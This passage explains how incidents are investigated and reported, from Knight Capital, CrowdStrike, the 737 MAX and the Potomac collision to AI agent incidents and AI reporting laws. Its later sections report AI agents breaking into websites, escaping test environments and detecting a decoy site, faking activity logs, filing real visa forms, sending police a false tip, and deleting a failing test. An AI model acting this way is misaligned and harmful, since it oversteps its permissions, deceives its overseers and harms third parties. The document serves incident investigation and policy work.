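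A simple calculation could have provided that guidance. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of trading. If an hour off the market would have cost it $1 million in lost business, disconnecting would have been worthwhile for a one in ten chance of avoiding a single minute of such trading, or a one in 400 chance of avoiding 40 minutes. By the end, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

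Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It changed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

### CrowdStrike and the case for staged release

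CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent customers a new version of a file that helps the software recognise attacks. Loading the file caused a memory error that crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

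Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty update file protected machines that hadn't received it yet. Machines that already had it kept crashing and restarting, often before they could download a correction, so staff had to delete the file from many of them by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows machines online with the software was back to about 99% of its usual level, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

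According to its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software first to its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file was not part of a new version, so these precautions didn't apply to it. CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March. It later promised to try such files on a small group of machines before sending them more widely, according to The Stack's *CrowdStrike RCA leaves a lacuna firm rebuts vulnerability claims*.

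Updating a small group of machines first greatly limits the damage a faulty update can do. Suppose a company has ten million machines to update and starts with 10,000. If the update crashes every machine, the damage stops at 10,000. If it crashes only a fraction f of them, the chance that the first group has no crashes is about e<sup>−10,000f</sup>. This falls to 5% when f is three in 10,000, by the same rule that applies to failure-free tests. A fault that causes no crashes in the first group is therefore likely to crash fewer than 3,000 of the ten million machines.

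The calculation assumes that the first machines resemble the rest, that someone is watching them and that the fault appears before the next stage. Knight's gradual installation did not meet the last condition, because the orders that would use the new code didn't arrive until 1 August. Staged release also creates a risk by running two versions side by side. At Knight, one of the eight servers interpreted the same flag differently from the other seven.

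A fault that crashes machines as soon as they load a file will show up within minutes. Even a ten-minute wait after updating the first group of machines would probably have caught the fault in CrowdStrike's update. Security companies have a reason to hurry, since customers remain exposed to new attacks while an update waits, but this wait would have delayed protection by only ten minutes.

### The decision to keep the 737 MAX flying

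Grounding an airliner type strands passengers and costs airlines a lot of money, so regulators often let aircraft fly while the manufacturer prepares a repair. The FAA did this after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018. It ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling a failure of MCAS, the program that had pushed the aircraft's nose down, and Boeing began to redesign the software.

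That December, FAA engineers estimated the remaining risk, assuming that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly to the fault. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes, found that they had predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over about 30 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, even with the instructions in force. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the exact figures as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths. Under the FAA's method, an estimate above 0.02 requires at least a mandatory order to airlines. The MAX estimate was 770 times that limit, but the FAA had already issued such an order in November.

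The FAA expected Boeing to have a repair ready by July 2019, so the risk over the next seven months mattered most to the decision. A rough calculation makes that risk look small. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, which means one crash in about 9,350 aircraft-years. A fleet of 390 flying for seven months accumulates about 230 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash before the repair would be about 2%.

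But that figure depends heavily on how pilots react. If the number of crashes rises in proportion to the share of pilots who fail, the result changes quickly:

| Pilots who fail to react properly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 2% |
| 1 in 20 | 77 | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 22% |
| 1 in 4 | 385 | 46% |

There was little evidence for the figure of one in 100 in the top row. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react to this kind of failure within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that he had once chosen the same figure for a different analysis. The pilots he consulted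 gave very different answers, so he settled on an average that fitted his own experience.

The FAA was relying on its instructions to pilots to contain the fault, so their effect was worth measuring first. It could have checked its assumption with ordinary airline pilots in a simulator. Supporting a claim of one failure in 100 with 95% confidence would have required testing about 300 pilots without a failure. But if the true rate had been one in four, a test of just ten pilots would have had a 94% chance of producing at least one failure.

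It's unclear exactly how officials weighed the MAX estimate. The FAA declined to discuss it with a National Academies expert panel. The panel's report, *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), found that the FAA's guidance considered only single best estimates of risk, without a full range of uncertainty, and that the FAA had no documented process for independent review. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told congressional staff that he wasn't familiar with the estimate's details. He defended the decision to wait for the repair by saying that pilots are part of the system.

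Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 Max aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet at risk to 387. The second crash, on 10 March 2019, brought the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the 737 Max three days later, after every other major regulator had done so. FLYING reports that senior officials overruled engineers who wanted an immediate grounding, but AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* says that the FAA was waiting for more detailed data and didn't override internal recommendations. The Transportation Department's inspector general later told the FAA to document how it makes such decisions, according to HSToday.

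### What to show before restarting

The FAA cleared the MAX to return to service on 18 November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. HSToday reports that the FAA itself checked that the design changes met its rules, a job it often delegates to Boeing's staff. But some of the evidence was still not independent. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, a time that the 2018 estimate had got wrong.

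Before restarting a system after a serious incident, the people responsible should be able to show that:

- they understand the failure, or have removed or switched off everything that could have caused it;
- the repair works in the conditions of the original incident and in similar ones;
- they have found and dealt with the damage, including altered data and stolen passwords;
- a monitor would detect a recurrence, and someone has the authority to stop the system again at a stated limit;
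- somebody who doesn't benefit from an early restart has checked the evidence.

How strictly to apply this list depends on how much harm another failure would do. Operators can often return a website to an earlier version known to work, even before anyone has explained the fault, particularly if they readmit users gradually. The shop with the half-moved database could reopen before anyone knew why the agent deleted the originals so early, provided the agent stayed switched off and a separate program had accounted for all million records. An airliner needs the full explanation before it returns to service, because another failure can kill everyone aboard.

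Regulators sometimes allow operation to continue on temporary measures, which can last longer than anyone intended. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that a safety feature in the MAX's engines can let smoke into the cockpit. The inspector general urged the FAA to warn pilots and to monitor how long airlines take to install a permanent solution, since every new aircraft Boeing builds adds to the work. Permission to operate on a temporary measure should therefore have an expiry date, so that the aircraft stop flying unless somebody justifies an extension.

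## Learning from near misses and finding causes

Serious accidents are too rare for engineers to learn everything they need from them, so investigators also study events that stopped short of an accident and ask how close each one came.

### How close a reactor came to damage

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to estimate how close events at every American reactor came to damaging the core. Its analysts take a computer model of the plant and mark as failed whatever failed during the event. They then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the core would have been damaged. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines a precursor as an event for which this chance was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor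 as one for which it was at least one in 1,000. The one-in-a-million threshold can be raised for unexpected shutdowns, so that routine ones don't count as precursors.

In February 1996 a transformer at the Catawba plant in South Carolina shorted out during a storm, and one reactor lost its outside power. Both emergency generators started, but a breaker failed to connect one of them to the equipment it was meant to supply. Operators took nearly two and a half hours to close the breaker. The NRC put the chance of core damage at two in 1,000.

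The real calculation covers a great many combinations of failures, but invented numbers can show the principle. The power loss and the faulty breaker both happened, so each has a probability of 1. Suppose the other generator had a one in 20 chance of failing during those hours, and the crew then had a one in 25 chance of not restoring power or cooling in time. The result is

1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002

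Before anything has failed, the same route to core damage is far less likely. If the plant loses outside power once in 30 years and the breaker fails one time in 100, the chance of core damage by this route is about one in 1.5 million per year.

Sometimes a safeguard is broken but nothing happens because it isn't needed. In 2024, a backup generator at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania would not have worked for 96 days. To estimate the risk added by such a failure, analysts multiply the increase in yearly risk by the fraction of a year it lasted. For example, if losing the generator raised the yearly chance of core damage from one to three in 100,000, 96 days would add 0.00002 × 96/365, or about five in a million. The NRC placed the added risk from the actual event between one and ten in a million.

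Plant operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. According to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), analysts examined 24 of them closely, and there were ten precursors that year. The Susquehanna generator accounted for two of the ten because it was counted once for each reactor. The ten years to 2024 had 74 precursors, the fewest in any decade of the programme. The last significant precursor was in 2002, when serious damage was found to the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

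The NRC takes the lack of any rising trend as a sign that its oversight works, but the count of precursors is a poor measure of safety because it weights every event equally. Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, carried about 65% of the decade's total risk. One more event like them would have raised the total risk by about a third, but the count only from 74 to 75. Most of the models also leave out fires and floods inside the plant, which analysts have to estimate separately.

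### Davis-Besse in 1977

Davis-Besse also had an earlier near miss, whose lessons could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. On 24 September 1977 a false signal shut a valve and cut off the water to one of the steam generators that carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before it stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Yet the level gauge on the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, rose to its maximum because boiling in the reactor was pushing water into the tank. The operators trusted the gauge and cut back the emergency cooling.

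Operators at Davis-Besse found the open valve and blocked it. The President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island put the delay at about 20 minutes, while the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* gives 25. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

Eighteen months later the water supply to the steam generators failed at Three Mile Island, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve again stuck open, the gauge read high and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. This time the reactor had been near full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

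Both the NRC and the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had investigated the 1977 event. One of the company's engineers had warned colleagues in early 1978 that the same mistake at higher power could damage the fuel. But nobody gave operators at other plants clear instructions for dealing with it, and the President's Commission listed this among several warnings that the company and the NRC had disregarded.

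### Do near misses and accidents occur in a fixed ratio?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports and found one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle. Many concluded that reducing the small events at the bottom would reduce the serious ones at the top in proportion.

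Heinrich's original records have never been found, so nobody can check his figures. Later statistics don't fit a fixed ratio of injuries to deaths. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate of recorded injuries in private industry fell by more than a third between 2006 and 2019, while the rate of fatal injuries among all workers fell by only about a sixth. Some of the gap may come from employers recording a smaller share of minor injuries, which would be another reason not to rely on the triangle.

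The best-known counterexample is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated and found that the refinery's recorded injury rate in 2004 had been the lowest in its history and well below the industry average.

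Injury rates mostly reflect slips, cuts and strains, which a refinery can prevent with handrails and gloves without making a tower any less likely to overfill. Records of earlier releases and start-ups were more relevant, because near misses help to predict an accident when they share its causes. The same vent system had had eight serious releases of flammable material in the years before the accident, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high in most earlier start-ups. If a refinery added the eight releases to its hundreds of slips, the total would barely change.

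### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac that crossed below the approach to runway 33. The route's maximum altitude was 200 feet, and the aircraft collided at 278 feet. Even at 200 feet, a helicopter following the eastern bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path.

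Aircraft had come close to each other there many times. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports 15,214 occasions in the 39 months to December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The airport handled 944,179 commercial flights in and out over the same period.

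The FAA was already monitoring collision risk across the country, but Washington did not stand out. One measure was how often cockpit systems order pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Washington had 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. But the systems withhold these orders below 900 feet during descent, partly to avoid false alarms, so the measure missed encounters close to the runway. The FAA also combined all traffic at each airport, so its figures did not show helicopters separately.

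Another FAA system uses radar data to flag risky encounters, and it flagged 874 around Washington between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. They classified none of the 874 as a near midair collision, though pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period.

Radar data could have revealed the pattern, but nobody routinely used it for this purpose. The Army didn't ask the FAA for data and had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flights, so it didn't know how often they flew too high. In the 13 months before the collision, 49% of flights on the part of Route 4 where it happened had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Helicopter crews often didn't know that they had set off an alarm in an airliner. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

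Some people did see the danger. The Air Current reports that on 24 May 2013, a controller told a helicopter at the same place to "pass behind" a regional jet, then accidentally turned it the wrong way. The jet aborted its landing and both aircraft landed safely. A group of tower controllers then proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4, and repeated the advice in later years. Homendy's (2026) testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, says members recalled that senior managers didn't explain why the FAA hadn't adopted the proposal. The group also asked for danger spots to be marked on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its chart rules reserved "hotspots" for movements on the ground.

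The figure of 15,214 overstates the danger, because it comes from radar alone and includes encounters in which the pilots could see each other and were keeping apart as the rules allowed. Analysts also could not easily compare Washington with other airports, because there was no agreed definition of "too close". The NTSB has asked the FAA to write one and publish a database of encounters that meet it.

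The 85 very close encounters are harder to excuse. None ended in a collision, but by the rule for failure-free tests, that record supports only a claim that fewer than one such encounter in 28 ends in a collision. At 2.2 encounters a month, that limit would still allow a collision about every 13 months. A longer record without collisions would have supported a lower estimate, but only if traffic had stayed the same.

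### How independent investigation works

The NTSB could criticise the FAA so bluntly because it is a separate agency that neither runs nor regulates air traffic control. Under international rules, air accident investigations exist solely to prevent further accidents, and other proceedings deal with blame and liability. American courts can't use NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

Investigators also depend on recorders built to survive a crash, and pilots accept microphones in the cockpit partly because the law restricts who may hear the recordings. The animations shown at the NTSB's final meeting on the Washington collision included audio of air traffic control radio calls, but presented the cockpit conversation only as a written transcript (Banning, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*).

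These protections don't guarantee cooperation. Homendy reports that the FAA repeatedly failed to supply information it had agreed to provide. Some air traffic staff feared retaliation and spoke to investigators only because they had retired or were about to.

Investigators can recommend changes before they finish an investigation. On 11 March 2025, six weeks after the collision, the NTSB urgently asked the FAA to ban helicopters from that stretch of Route 4 whenever runway 33 was in use for landings. Three days later the FAA removed the stretch from its charts altogether, and the NTSB closed the recommendation, noting that the FAA had done more than it asked. The NTSB made 50 more recommendations in its final report. It publishes and grades the replies to its recommendations, so anyone can see which are still open.

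NTSB can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, though. After two sightseeing aircraft collided in Alaska in 2019, it recommended that air tour operators in busy areas carry equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions and warns the pilot. In November 2024 the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate. The jet in the Washington collision two months later had no such equipment. NTSB's simulation suggests that the equipment would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, instead of about 20.

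### One accident, two theories

The simplest explanation of the Washington collision is a chain of events. The controller asked the jet's pilots to switch to runway 33 and told the helicopter crew, but the word "circling" didn't come through on the helicopter's radio. The instructor on the helicopter said he had the jet in sight and would keep clear of it, but he was probably looking at another aircraft or had lost track of the jet. About 17 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but someone aboard the helicopter pressed a transmit button and blocked those words.

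Each link is useful to know about. But a chain has no natural beginning, and investigators who work backwards from the crash tend to stop at the last person who could have prevented it. Four writers have offered broader accounts:

- Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complicated, and spread trouble so quickly, that occasional accidents are unavoidable.
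- James Reason, a psychologist, looked for weaknesses that designers and managers had left in the defences long before anyone made the final error. The Swiss cheese picture is his.
- Jens Rasmussen, an engineer, thought that people under pressure to save money and effort gradually adapt their work until they reach the limit of what is safe.
- Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, treats safety as a control problem.

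Rasmussen's account fits the years before the Washington collision well. As arrivals came closer and closer together, controllers coped by sending some jets to runway 33 and letting helicopter pilots keep themselves clear of other traffic. Supervisors often gave one controller both helicopters and airliners to handle, and from 2023 they no longer had to write down why. Controllers called this "make it work", and because it did work night after night, nobody had much reason to notice how little margin was left. On this account, the remedy is to relieve the pressure and make the limit visible. The NTSB's recommendations include recording every decision to combine two controllers' jobs and the reason for it.

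Leveson's approach starts from the state to avoid, in this case a helicopter and a landing jet in the same place. The route should have kept them apart, but the FAA hadn't designed it to do that. Three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed it did. Two of the four pilots interviewed from the jet's airline had never heard of the helicopter routes. The controller relied on the helicopter crew to avoid the jet, with only their report that they could see it. The jet's cockpit system warned its crew of traffic but, by design, didn't issue instructions to climb or descend at that height. The remedy here is to design the route to keep aircraft apart and to give both crews better information about each other, which the NTSB also recommended.

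The two accounts are compatible, and a good investigation would probably reach most of these findings without naming either. The accounts help investigators ask questions that a chain of events leaves out. Perrow's is less helpful for this accident, since controllers had identified the danger and proposed a practical way to remove it. Researchers applying several methods to the same accident get overlapping lists of causes, but nobody has shown that one method prevents more accidents than another.

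### Blameless reviews

Companies that run large computer services usually investigate their own incidents. After a serious one, the engineers write down what happened minute by minute, what damage it did, what contributed to the incident, and who will fix what by when. Many companies, including Google, make these reviews blameless, which means they assume people acted sensibly given what they knew at the time and don't punish honest mistakes.

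At Knight Capital, a technician forgot to install new code on one of eight servers. If a manager blamed and dismissed the technician without looking further, the next technician would be just as likely to miss a server. In a blameless review, investigators would ask why a person had to copy the code by hand, why nobody checked the result and why staff received 97 emails about the fault without recognising them as a warning. The technician would also be more likely to give them an honest account.

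The weak point is the repair work that follows a review. The engineers who must make the repairs also have new features to build, and a month after an outage they tend to put the features first. Google's published handbook requires at least one high-priority repair task after any outage that affected users. Companies rarely publish how many of these tasks they finish, so outsiders have little evidence of whether the reviews work. Cloudflare is a partial exception, since it reported completing its repair programme after the November 2025 outage. But its second outage came 17 days after the first, while that work was still under way.

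Hospitals have better data, but the findings are discouraging. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) examined 302 reviews from eight years at one American teaching hospital. Only about a third had led to any proposed solution, most commonly training, and the same kinds of event kept recurring. A hospital could complete all the proposed training and still have the same problem, so it has to check whether the events stop as well as whether the training was done.

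### Investigating an AI agent

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, has proposed something closer to an air accident investigation for AI agents. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some broke out of test environments or gave themselves extra access, while others faked results or tried to hide what they had done. These incidents can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed or how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

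In July 2026 METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone, and whether something in its training caused the behaviour. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts (the stored record of an agent's inputs, reasoning and actions), interview staff and search the training data.

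Suppose a company asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the one test that fails. It may have misread the request, or it may have known that the company wanted a working program and deleted the test anyway. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone can't show which explanation is right. According to the post, researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found harmless explanations.

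Investigators can rerun the model to help tell the explanations apart. Suppose the agent deletes the test in 40 of 100 repeat runs, and the investigators then add an instruction to keep all tests. If the deletions drop to two in 100, a misunderstanding is the likelier explanation. If they stay near 40, it isn't, and the investigators can search the training data for tasks in which deleting a test earned a reward. They could also retrain the model without those tasks to see whether the behaviour disappears, though this would be slow and expensive. Air accident investigators can test other pilots in a simulator, but they can't repeat the original events with the same crew.

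METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests that investigators release basic facts sooner. It also wants independent researchers to lead the work or at least review it in depth. Unlike the NTSB, METR has no legal power to demand evidence and depends on what a developer agrees to share. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR took no payment for its inquiry at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI could redact non-public information.

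## Reporting incidents: who must tell whom, and what goes unreported

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

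Reporting systems exist to pass such warnings on. A mandatory system requires people to report certain events. US airlines, for example, must report accidents to the NTSB. A voluntary system accepts whatever people choose to send. Either kind can be confidential, which means the recipient knows who sent a report but keeps the name secret. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) also include reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups, and recommend a system for AI that combines all these sources.

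### Confidential reports from pilots

After the Dulles crash the FAA invited pilots to report their mistakes, but many were reluctant to report them to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers.

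On the paper form, the reporter's name and phone number go on a strip at the top. An analyst may call to ask for details. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, mails it back without keeping a copy, and removes anything else from the report that could identify the person, such as the airline or the exact time. The stamped strip is the pilot's proof that they reported. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it still records the violation but waives the fine or suspension, provided the pilot reported within ten days, didn't break the rule deliberately and has had no other violation in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or incompetence, and NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes with the name attached.

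This arrangement produces detailed accounts of mistakes that nobody else would have heard about, but it can't measure how often they happen, because NASA doesn't know what share of them people report. If reports of crews flying at the wrong altitude rise from 40 to 80, the mistake may have become twice as common, or crews may have become twice as likely to report it. Pilots have the most to gain from the waiver when they suspect that a controller noticed the mistake, so a new radar alarm could increase reports even if pilots were flying more accurately.

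### What doctors leave out

Doctors in most countries can report suspected drug reactions to a regulator. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) gathered 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated how many reactions go unreported by comparing these reports with a more thorough count, for instance from hospital records. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

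In the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of reactions went unreported, so 60 reports could mean about 330 reactions or 3,000. Dividing the number of reports by 0.06 therefore does not reliably correct for underreporting.

Regulators can still detect many dangerous drugs, because they compare reports with one another instead of counting events. Suppose a new drug has 200 reports, of which 20 describe liver injury, while all other drugs together have 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 describe liver injury. The proportional reporting ratio is

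(20 / 200) / (1,000 / 100,000) = 10% / 1% = 10

Liver injury's share of reports is ten times as large for the new drug as for the others. If doctors had reported only half as many reactions of every kind, all four numbers would halve and the ratio would still be 10. A common rule of thumb is to look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

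The comparison is unreliable when something affects the reporting of one drug and one reaction together. For example, a newspaper story linking the new drug to liver damage would prompt doctors to report liver damage in patients taking it. The ratio may also be high because the drug is given to people whose livers were already failing. A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but regulators need other evidence before they conclude that the drug caused the damage.

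### Current duties for AI developers

Laws in the European Union and California already require the developers of the largest AI models to report some incidents, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three identify these developers partly by the amount of computation used to train their models. California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk.

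| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred |

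In California, the 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police. In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's memo on the law, reproduced by Longterm Wiki. A company that spends two months deciding what happened could therefore meet New York's deadline but miss California's. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law that also takes effect in 2027.

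The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. The definition covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if someone is hurt as a result. It also covers loss of control that injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, even if this causes no harm, as long as the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

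An incident report in California needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. Members of the public can also file reports, but the state is only required to review those from developers. Both kinds of report are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without names.

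The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds deadlines for a first report. Signatories have two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. They must file a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The code therefore requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if it causes none of the harms listed in the Act, which arguably doesn't require this.

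### How the rules worked in 2026

OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" of the California law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, so the intrusion could have qualified only under the law's deception category.

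Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine that category's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, so an attack on a real company was arguably outside its design. Whether the agents had deceived OpenAI was unclear in July. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue than when Snow spoke. But the developer would still have to connect a theft of test answers to a risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must answer these difficult questions before it knows whether to report, even though reports are meant to help answer them.

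The California law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing it. By that standard, a reporting threshold that excludes the best-known AI incident of the year is too high. OpenAI apparently agrees, since it asked California in August to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

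OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta report that the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although it's still unclear whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report at all. The Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but this guidance isn't binding.

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a much milder case. It had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real visa application form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them. No state law would have required a report, since the applications injured nobody and had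 no plausible connection to a catastrophe. But the model had acted outside the limits of its test without being told to, and Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks this looks a lot like a control incident under the federal guidance.

In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police learned in early October what had happened. They complained of a delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by weeks, but a rule requiring developers to report incidents within 15 days of discovering them would probably have made no difference.

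The laws also miss incidents at companies that test models without developing them. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an incident in October 2026 at Trajectory Labs, a testing company that gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they probed for hidden pages, tried to inject database commands and impersonated staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site. The agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back to it twice.

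Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch and Trajectory both published detailed accounts, though no regulator required them to. Trajectory's account disclosed a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers get consent beforehand, watch the test while it runs and report fully afterwards. Neely thinks each was candid partly because it knew the other would publish. A company whose agents break into a website that keeps poor logs would not have this reason to be candid.

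Outsiders have found several incidents that developers hadn't disclosed. Researchers found that OpenAI agents had attacked Australian government websites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found edits by OpenAI's agents in its own records (Willison, 2026). Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government about a breach of a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

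These discoveries show that some incidents go unreported, but they don't give a rate comparable to Hazell and Shakir's, because nobody has made a thorough count of incidents to compare with the disclosures.

### Proposals and objections

GovAI, a think tank, published seven recommendations for lawmakers in September 2026, in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Most of them match a gap that became visible that year:

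| GovAI recommends | Example of the gap |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | If a firewall stops an agent's break-in, the state laws usually require no report |
| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | The visa forms and the police tip both came from tests |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR could examine only what OpenAI agreed to |
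| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Outsiders often find agent activity without being able to identify the operator |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Many organisations delete logs after 90 days |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | A company that reports may supply evidence against itself |
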